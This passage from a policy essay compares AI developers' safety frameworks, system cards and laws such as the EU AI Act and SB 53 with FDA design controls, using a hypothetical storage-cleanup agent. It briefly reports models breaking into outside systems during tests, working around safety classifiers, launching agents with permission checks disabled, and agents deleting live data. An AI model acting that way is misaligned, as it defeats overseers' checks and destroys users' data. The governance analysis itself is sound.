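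| Part of a design file | Rating | What is public | What is missing or unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Partial | Banned uses, and who may have versions with fewer safeguards | The job a particular agent will do |
| Requirements | Partial | Capability levels that call for stronger safeguards | In many cases, the test result that would show a model has reached one |
| Hazard analysis | Partial | Threat models for catastrophic or severe harm | The same analysis for ordinary losses, such as a deleted database |
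| Traceability | Mostly absent | Anthropic's table matching capability levels to safeguards | Links from each hazard to a control and a test, which may exist internally |
| Verification protocol | Partial | Tests, results and the model version tested | Signed protocols and raw records |
| Validation | Partial | Findings from the companies' own use of their models | Performance inside a customer's agent |
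| Change control | Mostly present | Version histories, change logs and new cards for updated models | How staff approve changes during development |
| Independent review | Partial | Outside tests of some risks | Outside review of the whole file at every release |

Some gaps are unavoidable, since Anthropic cannot know what job each customer's agent will do.

The gap in requirements is harder to excuse. A device maker has to decide before a test what result would cross a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the company's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the models fall short of the higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what result would have crossed it.

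One of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated AI research, does include a number. A model can meet it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of the automation. Mowshowitz reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He disputes the company's decision that its model had not met the threshold. METR's estimate and the threshold may not measure quite the same thing, but the number still gives outsiders something definite to argue about.

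### Hazards, tests and real use

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a device maker's risk file. The company's policy requires each report to set out the threats, the evidence about the model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. ISO 14971 follows much the same order. The August report on misalignment is built around eight numbered claims. One is that the company has considered enough threats, which is hard to check in any hazard analysis.

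Anthropic also updates its risk analysis when something goes wrong, as ISO 14971 requires of device makers. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", up from "very low".

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios are highly uncertain because there is little historical data. The company uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to work on first.

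Model makers also learn about some hazards late. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of test results. OpenAI already tracked cyber capabilities as a source of severe harm, so it had foreseen the type of hazard but not when a model would reach that level. The developer of the storage-cleanup agent can foresee hazards more easily because it chooses the agent's tools.

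The companies publish far more verification results than a device maker normally would. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and identifies which version of the model each set of tests used. One result shows why it matters to set a pass mark before testing. In a test of how well models can run online influence campaigns, a variant without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but they applied equally before the test, when a device maker would have had to set the pass mark.

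The companies' own staff provide some evidence from real use. Anthropic monitored its employees' use of Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. It found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses. If the storage-cleanup agent's model gave ten responses in each of its 26,000 runs a year, a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean 26 such events a year. The real number could be much lower or higher, because Anthropic's staff give the model different work. OpenAI simulates deployment with traffic from its internal coding agent, much as the developer uses past cases.

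### Who can change the rules and who checks

OpenAI and Anthropic both document changes well. OpenAI published a new card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for its October update and an addendum for another model later that month. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026, with a log of the differences. Anthropic's board approves each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also reviews the company's risk decisions.

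A complete log does not prevent a company from relaxing its own rules. Anthropic's rules once required evaluations every three months. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were of lower quality (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In a larger change in February 2026, Anthropic made its strongest commitments depend partly on what competitors do, because pausing alone could leave less careful companies in the lead. Under the 510(k) pathway, device makers also compare their products with those already on sale, but the FDA decides whether the comparison is good enough.

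Independent review has a similar weakness. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If the company judges that a model is below the threshold, the policy doesn't automatically require outsiders to check that judgement, although the Trust can request a review. A separate yearly third-party review examines whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

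When outside review does happen, Anthropic sets strict conditions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see nearly everything, and the company asks them to publish their disagreements. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but these test part of the model's behaviour rather than review the company's whole case for releasing it.

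A company may also release a model before publishing its safety documentation. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite earlier promises of transparency. Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Outsiders could not check the claim about testing, whereas an FDA inspector could ask a device maker to show its design file.

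### The European AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are the closest that AI law comes to design controls. Article 17 requires a quality management system that includes procedures for "design control and design verification". Article 9 requires the maker to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to deal with them in the same order of preference as ISO 14971. The maker must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The technical documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

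These duties depend on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment. The storage-cleanup agent would normally fall outside the list, even if it ran on the same model and could destroy the company's accounts. Makers of most listed systems also assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the file before release.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

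Separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Makers of these models must document them and give information to companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open-source models. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the Code's main demands on decision-making, which include basing each decision to develop or release a model on whether the systemic risks are acceptable, and documenting who is responsible for those risks at every level of the organisation. A device maker's design plan and design reviews serve similar purposes.

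The Code has shaped company documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Code and California's law. The framework describes how the company identifies risks, decides whether to accept them, assigns responsibility and changes the framework itself.

### American state laws and who must comply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. According to Anthropic, the law's other duties include reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days and protecting whistleblowers. Companies face fines for breaking the commitments in their frameworks, but each company writes its own, so a vague commitment is less likely to lead to a fine than a precise one. The law defines catastrophic risk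 as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so losing a year's invoices would fall far below the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The table assumes that the company building the agent does not develop frontier models.

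| Law | Duties of the model's maker | Duties of the company that builds the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation and information for builders; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | None, unless it modifies the model so heavily that it counts as its maker |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Information and technical access, under a written agreement with the builder | Risk management, technical documentation and quality management, if the agent has a high-risk use |
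| California SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | None |

The state laws therefore apply to the company that trains the model, although the agent's developer chooses the tools and permissions. In most of the 2025 and 2026 incidents in which agents deleted live data, those choices allowed an agent's bad decision to cause a loss. The written agreement under the AI Act would at least help a developer obtain information that suppliers now keep confidential, whereas the FDA's proposed master file would leave disclosure voluntary.

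### Standards for agents

Standards could give developers specific ways to meet duties that laws define only broadly. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, took on writing the standards that support the AI Act's high-risk rules, and delays in that work were a main reason those rules were postponed. Their draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. It covers high-risk AI in general rather than agents in particular.

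ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, requires them to assess risks and the system's effects on people. Its list of controls also covers documented requirements, verification and validation, but an organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The standard does not require a link from each hazard to a test.

Work on agents themselves is newer. NIST, the American standards agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which focuses on security, identity and the protocols agents use to communicate. Better rules on identity might have limited what the agent at PocketOS could do with the access token it found, but they would not require a developer to consider what happens if the storage system erases the last snapshot.

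A developer who wants a standard requiring both hazard analysis and traceability can still use medical device standards. IEC 62304 requires developers to document the links from each hazardous situation to the software involved, the cause, the risk control and the evidence that the control works.

### Approval by a regulator

Much of the debate about learning from the FDA has focused on approval, not design controls. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that foundation models need oversight like that of the riskiest medical devices. Developers would have to prove that a model was safe, regulators would examine the evidence directly, and the model would have to pass approval gates before reaching the market. The main attraction of this approach is that somebody outside the company could keep a model off the market.

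Carpenter and Ezell set out the difficulties in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a licence that depends on a minimum set of experiments, and identify four places where it fits frontier AI poorly:

- **The product is hard to define.** A regulator would have to decide whether it was approving the model, the agent or each new combination of tools.
- **Nobody knows the odds of some harms.** A drug trial can count heart attacks, but no experiment gives a reliable probability for a harm that nobody has imagined.
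- **Harm can spread.** A faulty implant mainly injures the patient who has it, while a dangerous model can affect people who never used it.
- **Several companies share the work.** The model's maker may pass every test before another company gives the model a delete tool.

Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to resolve some of these problems, and they do not conclude that approval is impossible. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided whether developers' safety arguments were adequate.

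Design controls can work separately from approval. The FDA exempts many moderate-risk devices from review before sale, but their makers must still follow design controls. The objections to approval are also weaker when a company applies the controls to itself. A regulator needs a definition of "agent" that works for the whole industry, but the developer of the storage-cleanup agent only needs to describe five tools and one job. The developer can also write down HAZ-1 and test RC-1 without knowing the odds of every possible harm.

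A company cannot create its own outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval. If it sells the agent, a customer could take that role by denying the agent access to the customer's databases until the customer has seen the traceability matrix and the raw results of TEST-1. The storage-cleanup agent works inside the company that built it, so the nearest equivalent is an accounts department with the authority to block the launch.
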